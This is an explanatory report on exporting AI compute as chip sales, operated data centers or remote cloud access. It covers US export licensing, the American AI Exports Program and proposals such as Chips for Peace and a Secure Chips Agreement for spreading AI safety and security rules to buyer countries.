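# Exporting AI Compute and the Spread of National AI Standards

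## What it means to export AI compute, and which rules can travel with it

AI compute is the hardware that artificial intelligence runs on: specialized chips, the servers that hold them, and the data centers that house, power and cool the servers. The term also covers access to this hardware over a network. Developers use compute to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters using large amounts of data, and running the finished model takes more. A country without enough compute can buy chips, let a foreign company run a data center on its soil, or rent computing time from abroad.

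Most of the world's supply of AI compute depends on a handful of American companies, and US law lets the government decide which foreign buyers may have the most advanced chips. This has led to the idea that the terms of sale could spread American AI rules to other countries. China also exports compute, on a smaller scale and with its own rules. Attaching rules to compute exports can involve several kinds of transaction and several kinds of rule, and much of the disagreement about the idea comes from failing to distinguish them.

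### Who makes AI compute and who holds it

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations AI models need. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the most widely used ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the output of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of that capacity. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, account for much of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a chip designed by an American company can go from the factory to a foreign buyer without entering the United States.

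Ownership is just as concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Compute is also concentrated geographically. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes for itself), and roughly 18 percent in the rest of the world.

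Who controls that remainder depends on what one counts. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. They counted the "cloud regions", or clusters of linked data centers, of nine large cloud providers, companies that rent out computing over the internet. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. These were spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* lists 87 of the 132 regions as run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European companies. Only 26 of the 132 are in the United States, so American companies must run at least 61 in other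 countries. The count shows which chips are available in each place, but not how many.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which made up 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects described as being for AI, the shares were 27 and 56 percent. The data end in the third quarter of 2024. The researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36 percent of the total value, so the true American share may well be higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, similarly reports that in 2025 American companies accounted for more than half of the investment value in AI data centers abroad and directly operated more than a quarter of the facilities.

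None of these shares amounts to government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) illustrates this with Switzerland, whose companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain while Swiss territory hosts one. A government has different options for a company headquartered in its country than for a site on its territory, but hosting either one doesn't give it control over what happens there.

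### Three forms of export

The simplest way to export AI compute is to sell the chips outright. The buyer owns them, installs them and decides who uses them. For example, the South Korean company SK Telecom bought Nvidia chips for a government-backed Korean language model and trained it on between 1,024 and 1,536 of them, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security's index of state-backed AI projects.

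In the second form, the chips go abroad but a company from the exporting country runs them. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud" has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips inside the emirate, and the American company Oracle operates it. Even this case is not clearly distinct from an outright sale, since the Abu Dhabi government is the listed owner and a local company, G42, provides the underlying infrastructure. For most of what follows, the operator matters more than the owner.

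The third form is remote cloud access. The chips stay in the exporting country, or in another country where its companies have data centers, and the customer logs in. The Decoder reports that Kenyan start-ups short of local machines do this, working at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then.

### How US licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts goods into numbered categories and uses performance thresholds to decide which AI chips fall into the controlled ones. Under the rules BIS issued in October 2023, the main measure is "total processing performance," which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A data center chip that scores 4,800 or more belongs to the most tightly controlled category. The H100 scores nearly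 16,000. A chip with a lower score can still qualify if its performance per unit of area is high enough.

To export a controlled item, the seller applies for a license, which is government permission to send the item to a given buyer. BIS can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions. A January 2026 rule lets BIS consider sales to China case by case for chips with performance up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. BIS can also approve a data center operator in advance as a "validated end user", and the operator then receives chips without a license for each shipment as long as it meets set requirements.

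Where a buyer is headquartered can matter more than where the goods are going. Under guidance that BIS issued on May 31, 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring explains, a seller needs a license for any country outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia is therefore also covered. The guidance settled a doubt left by the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 rule that would have required licenses worldwide and that BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025.

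US law reaches chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad needs the same permission as one shipped from the United States if it meets two conditions. First, it must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, it must be going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. The first condition is seldom in doubt for the relevant chips, because TSMC relies on American tools and Nvidia's designs are American. Washington can widen or narrow the rule's reach by changing the second condition alone. The January 2025 rule widened it by extending the list of covered destinations to the whole world, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub.

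### Three kinds of standards

People who talk about exporting "AI standards" may mean laws, security requirements or technical conventions. Laws are what a state requires of those who build or use AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires risk assessments and incident reports from developers whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Security requirements cover who may enter a data center, whom it may serve, and how its operator accounts for every chip. Technical conventions are the software platforms, interfaces and test methods that engineers build around, such as CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips.

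Policy papers often treat different kinds of rules as if they were the same. A July 2025 order created the American AI Exports Program to promote packages of American AI technology abroad, and IFP's recommendations for the program say it should "establish American and allied-led standards". Some of IFP's concrete proposals, such as customer checks and measures against smuggling, are security requirements. IFP also proposes toolkits that foreign governments could use to evaluate American models themselves. The toolkits are the closest of these proposals to law, but a foreign regulator would use them to check models against its own country's law.

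A country could run its ministries on Nvidia chips, secure its data centers to American specifications, and still pass an AI law copied from the European Union. Evidence that American hardware conventions have spread therefore doesn't by itself show that American legal rules have spread too.

### Four channels

License conditions are the most direct way to attach rules to exported compute. The exporting state sets the terms, the buyer accepts them, and a breach can lead to penalties or the denial of later licenses. These conditions suit security requirements, which apply to a particular building and set of machines. But they bind only the parties to the transaction, so one company's agreement to screen its customers places no obligation on a neighboring data center run by another company.

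The operator's home law can apply abroad because international law recognizes a state's claim over its nationals, including companies, as well as its authority over its own territory. Richardson and colleagues call this claim a "jurisdictional hook". Both the United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. On the same basis, the United States could require an American cloud company to keep records on foreign customers, verify what AI developers say about their computing, or cut off a customer who breaks a rule.

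Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could reach 76 percent of world compute capacity through such a hook. They add the 54 percent located there to 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. But the 54 percent describes large data centers in general, and the calculation treats China like any other foreign country. Using Epoch AI's shares for AI compute, and applying the 56 percent figure for AI projects only to foreign compute outside China, gives about 82 percent (72 plus 56 percent of 18). Both totals measure where Washington could assert a claim, but the host country has a claim too, and the outcome of a conflict depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any treaties.

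A rule must also be law at home to travel with exported compute, and it stops applying abroad if it is repealed at home. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) treats the order as a precedent for such checks, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

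Technical dependence can arise without any legal claim. Engineers learn one platform and write their software for it, which makes it hard to switch. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the state-backed infrastructure projects in its index. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, even though governments started these projects largely to become less dependent. Products marketed as sovereign may not help much. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and concludes that they give buyers more domestic control but often just rearrange the dependence. Dependence may be starting to fall, since the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent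 when the index came out in April 2026 to 37 percent in an update with data to June. Dependence by itself spreads only technical conventions. It affects a country's law only if someone uses it as leverage, that is, to obtain a concession because the other side would lose more from having no deal.

When governments bargain over AI compute, one offers access to chips and the other promises something in return, which can be anything within its power, including legislation. The Decoder reports that the United Arab Emirates excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. Bargaining is the only channel that can directly change the importing country's laws, but it is slow. IFP notes that American officials worked intensively for a year on the Emirati agreements and could not do the same for dozens of countries at once.

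### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose a ministry wants 10,000 AI chips to run public services and train a model in the national language. Its country is not a close American ally, and chip sales there need a US license. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) gives a price range of tens of thousands of dollars per chip, so the chips alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If they are H100s, they would be about 0.06 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

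Suppose the ministry buys the chips outright. Washington then has the most leverage before they ship. It can ask who will own and use them, demand guards, locks and an inventory, forbid resale, and withhold the license until it is satisfied. Once the chips are running, it sees very little. Cloud companies routinely collect usage records, but as Ansari points out, those records do not cover machines that a customer runs on its own premises, and export controls include no means of their own for checking use after the sale. A license can require reports and inspections, so IFP's claim that direct sales surrender "both visibility and control" at the border is slightly too strong. But how well those requirements work depends on the ministry's cooperation.

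Washington also cannot take the 10,000 chips back. It can refuse the next license and tell American companies to stop providing support and updates, but the chips would keep working. How much refusing a license hurts depends on how soon the ministry needs more chips. That may be soon, because the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

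If an American cloud company instead installs the same 10,000 chips in the ministry's capital and runs them, the chips still cross a border, so Washington can still set license conditions, and it can fine the company at home for breaking them. During use, the operator knows who its customers are, how many chip-hours each consumes, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. In tests that Ansari cites, software identified AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise what they are doing. Washington learns any of this only if a law or a license condition requires the company to report it. Washington can withdraw the service by ordering the company to close the account. But the building is on foreign soil, and the ministry's government could seize it. Companies can buy insurance against seizure through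 US development finance.

With remote access, the 10,000 chips stay in the United States. An ordinary export license therefore doesn't apply, and any conditions have to come from rules on cloud companies or from the contract. A US rule of November 2026 closes part of this gap where the customers are Chinese. The operator can see the same things it would see if the chips were in the capital, and it can end access within minutes, leaving no hardware for anyone to seize.

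The ministry can also see that remote access gives the exporter the most control. It is therefore the form a cautious government will least want for tax records or hospitals, and many countries have laws requiring such data to stay at home. IFP proposes offering data centers inside the country with confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while the chips process it. That should ease the ministry's worry about spying. But the operator would see billing records and power readings and little of the work itself, which weakens one of the security arguments for having an American operator.

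Nothing described so far changes the country's AI law. If Washington wants the country's parliament to require developers to report serious AI incidents, it has to bargain for that, and the form of export affects the timing. With an outright sale, Washington loses leverage as it delivers the chips, so it would want the law passed first, or would ship 2,000 chips now and 8,000 after the vote. With a cloud service, it could threaten to withdraw the service for as long as the contract runs, though a ministry that expects this threat has good reason to keep a second supplier.

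## The case for selling widely

Supporters of selling American AI compute widely expect American standards to spread along with the products once enough countries build on American chips and software. They think Washington could then skip most of the work of negotiating AI laws with each government separately. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls this a strategy of diffusion and finds support for it mainly among American businesses and among analysts who expect powerful AI to arrive gradually.

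Diffusion became official US policy in July 2025. President Trump's Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), set a goal of having "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" be "adopted worldwide". The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) the same day. The plan's chapter on exports says the Commerce and State Departments are to work with industry to send allies packages of "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards", according to the law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*.

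Trump's order doesn't define "governance models", but it directs the Secretary of State to help partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulation and to look for foreign rules that put American products at a disadvantage. The Action Plan calls for no new federal AI regulation, as PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* points out. *America's Audacious AI Export Move*, from the business school IMD, describes the offer as American technology plus light-touch regulation, in place of the European Union's heavier approach. So the legal model on offer is mostly restraint. This makes the argument hard to test, because a country could match the American model by passing no AI law at all, whether or not it had bought American chips.

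Supporters of selling widely saw the AI Diffusion Framework, with its worldwide license requirement, as the main obstacle. David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, complained in May 2025 that it "restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world" (quoted in CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race*, 2025). Matthew Mittelsteadt and Keegan McBride had already warned in *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race* that tighter export rules could drive other countries away from American technology. McBride repeated the point in the R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, which he co-wrote. It argues that poorly explained controls have led allied governments to try to replace American suppliers, even with local products that aren't ready.

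### How sales are supposed to spread standards

The argument depends on selling early. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Anton Leicht estimates that the United States has a couple of years to create "lasting path dependency" on its products. After that he expects subsidized Chinese competition, which is held back for now by a shortage of Chinese-made chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win*, from May 2025, attributes this delay to US export controls. Many advocates of wide sales therefore want to keep advanced chips from China while selling them almost everywhere else. Others, including Nvidia, would sell to China too.

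Once a country has installed one supplier's systems, switching to another becomes expensive. Matthew Rose, an executive at the American data company Snowflake, gives the example of China's customers in the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026). Their engineers learn to work with Chinese tools, Chinese companies maintain their equipment, and their data follows standards that suit Chinese platforms. American exporters hope for the same effect. IFP expects it to be stronger for cloud services than for chips sold outright, because a competitor has to replace a cloud company's platform and applications as well as its hardware. A country that has bought only the chips can run Chinese software on them.

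Programmers' habits also make switching harder. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* gives the fullest account of this. Researchers and developers prefer Nvidia's CUDA platform, and PyTorch, the most popular free library for machine learning, builds on it. LangChain, a free framework for AI agents, works with OpenAI's interface by default. A programmer in Jakarta who picks up the usual free tools may therefore end up with Nvidia chips and OpenAI models without comparing the alternatives. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in May 2025 that the platform that wins over AI developers will win in AI.

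The institute's main historical example is the mobile phone. Around 2000, a European standard, GSM, competed with an American one, CDMA. CDMA was technically better, but more companies adopted GSM, which had over 90 percent of the market by 2014. This is good evidence that a large installed base can beat a better product. It is weaker evidence for exporting packages from one country, because GSM was a shared standard that companies from many countries could build to. Operators that chose GSM adopted its technical conventions, but their governments kept writing their own telecommunications law.

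An early lead in hardware alone may not last very long. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months or so, then in three years the chips installed today will account for only about a sixteenth of all the computing power ever sold. A supplier that enters in 2029 would have missed a small part of the market. The first-mover argument therefore depends on the software, contracts and engineers' training outlasting the machines. CUDA's record suggests that they can, at least for chips. This is less clear for models, because Chinese open-weight models run on American chips, and a developer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code.

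Advocates differ most over how much selling American AI abroad would shape other countries' rules. The America First Policy Institute mainly means technical conventions, such as CUDA and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI agents to other software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects a more political but still modest effect, in which the use of American technical standards abroad would give Washington "a seat at the table" when other states draft rules on privacy, data security and model safety. Rose goes much further, writing that "architecture carries policy." He means that a country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI adopts American standards of privacy, security and accountability by default, and will find the choice almost impossible to reverse.

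Rose, whose company sells such systems, confuses a system's default settings with the settings a country has to accept. Software does come with defaults for who can see a patient's file and what the system records, and many customers never change them. But a legislature can require different settings, and a vendor that wants to keep the contract will usually supply them.

Dean Ball, the primary staff author of Trump's order, makes a narrower claim in *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, which he published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional after leaving the government. He imagines a Mexican drug cartel using AI on a large scale. Governments might want to cut it off from computing power everywhere, which would be easier if American companies ran a large share of the world's data centers, or if foreign operators followed American cybersecurity standards. Ball calls this a plausible later benefit,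 but stresses that the order didn't create any such power. His example concerns security requirements rather than laws.

### The comparison with electricity

Much of the case for selling widely rests on a belief about how technology makes countries powerful. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, told the Economic Innovation Group (EIG (2024)) that AI, like electricity, is a "general-purpose technology", one that can change most industries. An electric car, by contrast, is useful only for transport. General-purpose technologies can take decades to pay off. American power stations opened in the 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half of the power in the country's factories until about 1920, partly because owners had to rearrange the factories to benefit.

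If AI follows this pattern, the country that uses it most widely will gain the most, even if another country has better models. Denying a rival the newest chips would then achieve little, because a country can do a great deal with slightly older ones. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* summarizes an essay in which Mittelsteadt and a co-author draw this conclusion. They advise the United States not to count on its companies staying ahead of Chinese models, and they expect national competitiveness to depend on adoption.

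The comparison supports adoption at home more directly than it supports sales abroad. When a Brazilian hospital uses American AI, most of the productivity gain goes to Brazil, while the United States gets revenue and users. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper predicts that companies will put the revenue into research at home, and the chip industry offers a precedent. According to the America First Policy Institute, the United States accounts for 19 percent of world demand for semiconductors, but American companies hold 50 percent of the market and make about three-quarters of their sales abroad. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that each user supplies data and feedback that help developers improve their models, so a leading product tends to pull further ahead.

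Buyers have their own reasons to hurry. The America First Policy Institute cites Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, as saying that governments fear losing out in an economic "great divergence". Helberg leads Pax Silica, an initiative in which more than 20 countries have endorsed cooperation on supplies of minerals, energy and chips for AI. In August 2026 the State Department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

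The belief that AI will spread over decades is in some tension with the belief that the sales window is two years. If most of the world's hospitals and factories won't adopt AI until the 2030s, a late supplier should still find plenty of customers, unless the choices that governments and cloud companies make now bind later users. If AI improves much faster than electricity did, a country's share of the most powerful computing clusters could matter more than its number of foreign customers.

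### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program is the US government's attempt to put diffusion into practice. The order asks for a "full-stack" package, a single offer covering everything from chips to applications. Ball explains that the program covers more than chips because American companies might otherwise use public loans to build data centers abroad that then ran Chinese models. He would count that as a strategic loss despite the hardware sales.

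The International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the program, set the conditions in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (April 2026). A consortium here is a standing team of companies, led by an American "anchor member", that offers all five layers to at least one foreign market. It doesn't need to have found a buyer.

| Layer | What it covers | Main condition on suppliers |
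|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | At least 51 percent US content by value, with exceptions |
| Data | Data pipelines and labeling | No company from, or under the control of, a "country of concern" such as China |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51 percent American, with exceptions; no Chinese open-weight models |
| Security | Protection of models and systems | Same as for data |
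| Applications | Software for uses such as health care, farming or government | Same as for data |

The 51 percent hardware rule is flexible. US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. Commerce presumes that a package with at least 51 percent US content meets the content test, but can still reject it on other grounds. It can also accept a package that falls short. Without this flexibility, the rule could exclude many of the best offers, because TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan.

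As an exception to the rule on models, an American company may include an open-weight model from a friendly country if the company handles deployment, security and support itself. Commerce won't accept any open-weight model from a Chinese developer, which excludes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. But this restricts only what the consortium sells. The call doesn't prohibit a buyer from later downloading Qwen and running it on the same machines, so preventing the outcome Ball worries about would require a term in the contract or the export license.

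Foreign companies can join a consortium, but they normally can't be its main hardware supplier or provide its models. Commerce can make an exception for a "National Champion Enterprise", but only for a package intended for that company's home country. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) gives the example of Mistral, a French developer, which could supply the models for a package sold in France while American companies supplied the rest. Mistral couldn't use the exception to sell in Germany.

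A consortium that Commerce selects gets a place on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign buyers. It may also get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licenses and referrals to the agencies that provide public finance. Trump's order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance among the available tools. Commerce does not guarantee any of this, including the export license.

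American standards play a small part in the selection. The Action Plan recommended that officials support deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", as quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*. In the call, this became one of four considerations. Commerce looks at whether a package follows American cybersecurity frameworks "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets". The call does not require a buyer's government to change its laws. To influence those laws, the program relies on the indirect effects of market share and on whatever diplomats can negotiate separately.

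Commerce had received 78 applications by the June 30, 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). GPPi notes that officials said the number exceeded their expectations, while former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more. In mid-November Commerce chose 33 packages for the program, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Rose's employer, Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

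A full stack can be mostly software. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes Salesforce's package as AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other developers and run on American cloud infrastructure. A government that bought it might never own an AI chip. Almost 16 months passed between Trump's order and the first selections, which is a long time for a program whose supporters argue that the opportunity will last only a few years.

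### Objections to the program

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, May 2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil accept the goal of winning markets before Chinese companies do, but doubt that the program will achieve it. They object that Commerce names no target countries and leaves companies to work out what the national interest requires. They also question whether public support changes anything. The first project that officials promoted under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already had customers. If the deal would have happened anyway, taxpayers are helping to pay for exports without gaining any influence.

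The criticism about target markets is slightly overstated. The call states a general preference for markets where a buyer is choosing between American and Chinese technology and where US support could affect the decision. But Commerce can approve a package for any market, and it published no list of preferred ones. Winter-Levy and Tawil propose that the department name priority countries and require each applicant to identify the specific obstacle blocking a deal.

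Supporters reply that companies left to themselves will neglect some countries that matter to Washington. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* makes this case for poorer "swing states" that could buy from either supplier, where public loans can reduce a company's risk. Ball argues more concretely that a cheap loan can make a small data center worth building. Many governments want a data center on their own soil for public services, but small ones are expensive to run for what they deliver. This argument is a good one for a country such as Kenya, but it doesn't apply to South Korea. And as Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge in their own proposal, the deals that most need public support are also the most likely to end as expensive data centers with too few customers.

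Commerce planned to open a second route on November 30, which should help with some of this. It is for groups of companies pursuing a particular foreign deal, and they need to offer only the layers that the deal involves. Ball had wanted to simplify the main route too. He considers the consortium requirement his own mistake, since a company like Amazon already sells its partner Anthropic's models alongside those of competitors and shouldn't have to pick one arrangement. Rose defends the requirement because it stops any single company from qualifying alone, which he sees as a protection against favoritism. But Commerce set no minimum number of members and lets one member cover several layers, so the protection may be weak.

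Money is a harder problem. By IFP's count, the two main US agencies for financing exports and overseas investment can commit about $305 billion over six years, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Spread evenly, the public money is about $51 billion a year, or 8 percent of that investment, and it also has to pay for mines, power plants and the agencies' other projects. The America First Policy Institute, which strongly favors the program, shares the concern. It says the larger agency, the Development Finance Corporation, has never committed more than $12 billion in a year, and it wants the government to reserve up to a quarter of both agencies' limits for AI. A full quarter would be about $75 billion over the six years, which each year would equal about 2 percent of what the companies expected to invest in 2026.

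Two percent could still matter if it went to places that companies would otherwise avoid. Insurance against seizure or war can bring in private investors at little public cost, and the Development Finance Corporation typically funds less than half of a project. But sums of this size can't redirect the whole industry. Offering faster licensing also has limits, because it doesn't help where sellers need no license. According to the America First Policy Institute, most chip shipments to Malaysia don't need one.

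IFP also objects to the program's talk of American "dominance", a word that appears in both Trump's order and the opening of the Action Plan. Such talk is popular in Washington, but IFP expects it to put off foreign buyers who already worry about dependence. Officials have tried to answer that worry. When the program opened for applications, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of sharing a "sovereign AI stack with the world", but in his next sentence he promised to make America "the indispensable engine" of its allies' AI (Department of Commerce, 2026).

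Better wording wouldn't remove the conflict, because the first-mover argument assumes the same dependence that worries buyers. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) seeks a compromise by recommending common technical standards, so that a foreign customer can change vendors, while still aiming to "lock in an enduring advantage" for exporters from the United States and its allies. A ministry could then switch from Microsoft to Google fairly easily, but the same standards might also make it easier to switch to Alibaba.

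## The case for selling on conditions

Another way to spread rules with compute is to let a country have chips only if its government, or the company buying them, accepts certain obligations. Supporters of this approach doubt that countries will adopt American standards just because they buy American products, and want Washington to bargain while buyers still have few other suppliers. Winter-Levy's *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024) calls this a strategy of leverage.

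Exporters can attach conditions without selling less. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recommends that the United States finance data centers and training abroad while enforcing strong security standards. Supporters disagree about which conditions to attach, and some of their demands have little to do with AI.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a club of countries led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from acquiring high-risk systems. Countries that refused to join could lose access to advanced chips and cloud computing. The threat is credible because the United States and its allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

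The safety rules would be narrow. If tests showed that a model had no dangerous capabilities, each country could regulate it however it liked. An international body would publish the standards and each member would write them into its own law, because O'Keefe doesn't expect governments to let such a body regulate their AI companies directly. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a country that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from the club's chips and models. Unlike conditions in a single company's license, this plan would spread AI laws.

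Benefit-sharing is meant to make the bargain attractive to poorer countries. O'Keefe suggests subsidized access to AI models, help with adapting them, computing power for running them, or cash. He worries that a country might collect the benefits and then leave the club. Members could end its access to a model as soon as it left, but they couldn't recover cash or installed chips, so a cautious club would prefer to share online services.

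O'Keefe acknowledges several other problems. Chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, nobody yet knows how to verify their use at an acceptable cost, and governments may be lenient with their own AI companies. A more immediate problem for Washington is that members are supposed to regulate their own developers, but Trump's AI Action Plan calls for no new federal AI regulation. Without such a law of its own, the United States would struggle to justify cutting off Brazil for lacking one.

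### What buyers would have to accept

Lennart Heim, whom Winter-Levy describes as an analyst at the research organization RAND, has also urged Washington to use export licenses and compute deals to spread safety and security rules. Winter-Levy lists the main conditions he and O'Keefe have in mind. A company could accept some of them on its own, but others would require its government to act.

| Condition | What it would involve | Who would have to agree |
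|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reporting AI incidents | A company for its own systems; the government for a national duty |
| Protection of model weights | Guarding a model's trained parameters against theft, online and on site | The data center operator |
| Know-your-customer checks | Establishing who uses a new data center and looking for dangerous uses | The operator, or the government for all operators |
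| Chip registry | Recording where advanced chips are, to show that they haven't moved | The owner, or the government for all owners |
| National AI safety institute | Setting up a public body that works with its counterparts abroad | The government |

Winter-Levy adds that governments might have to promise that their AI companies will follow commitments like those in the Hiroshima Process, a set of AI principles from the G7 group of rich democracies.

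Washington could write protection of model weights, customer checks and chip records into one company's license, but to cover the company's competitors, it would have to bargain with the importing country's government. Heim and O'Keefe would generally limit these requirements to the large computing resources needed for the most advanced models, so a hospital buying a few servers wouldn't have to screen customers.

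### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes setting such conditions by treaty. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for the most advanced AI and check which countries followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would promise not to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency hadn't found compliant. A country that lost access could regain it by complying. The model for the agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has a similar rule for nuclear material.

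The agreement would need only a few members to work, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects these countries to regulate frontier AI themselves and to oppose any "compute haven" that attracts developers with weaker rules, as tax havens attract companies. The threat of a cutoff would also remain effective, because chips become outdated within a few years. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the relevant chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the agreement would not affect most of the industry.

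Belfield would build the system in four phases. It would start with a registry of advanced chips, which could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Members would then record who is responsible for each chip, with random audits, and later require security features in the chips themselves. They would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last phase. The system would therefore spread security practices first and put pressure on other countries' AI laws much later. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades.

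Belfield also expects complaints. The agreement would encourage smuggling, countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent a division between those that may have advanced chips and those that may not, and China might see the agreement as hostile. He replies that existing export controls already create these problems, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. That reply is weaker now than when he wrote it in September 2024, because since January 2026 the US government has been able to approve some advanced chips for China case by case, so China may not need a treaty to get them.

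Some researchers would use the same tools to stop the most dangerous AI development. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine chip registries, customer checks and export controls into a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt training above a set size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with similar limits but concedes that the political will for one doesn't yet exist.

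Under a related treaty draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, members would normally approve chip sales to one another, but not sales of chip-making equipment. A country that left the treaty could use its chips for a few years, whereas a chip factory could keep producing new ones for much longer. The same distinction would be useful in a milder agreement.

### Safety rules or military bases

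O'Keefe wants rules "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI". Others would ask for much more. Winter-Levy's examples include dropping the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and ending military exercises with China, as well as reducing trade imbalances with the United States, supporting it in UN votes and letting it use military bases.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, support some of these broader bargains. They would push the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, and they suggest asking India to lower trade barriers and switch from Russian to American oil and gas. But they think trading advanced chips for larger soybean purchases would be a poor use of leverage, even if it pleased an important group of American voters.

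A long list of demands makes it harder to spread AI standards because the demands compete. A government that has just agreed to host American troops will probably feel that it has done enough to get its chips. Broad demands are also harder for allies to enforce together. Japan and the Netherlands have a reason to help protect AI models from theft, but much less reason to risk their own sales so that India will buy American oil. O'Keefe would give allies formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members from acting alone. These procedures would probably rule out many of the broader demands.

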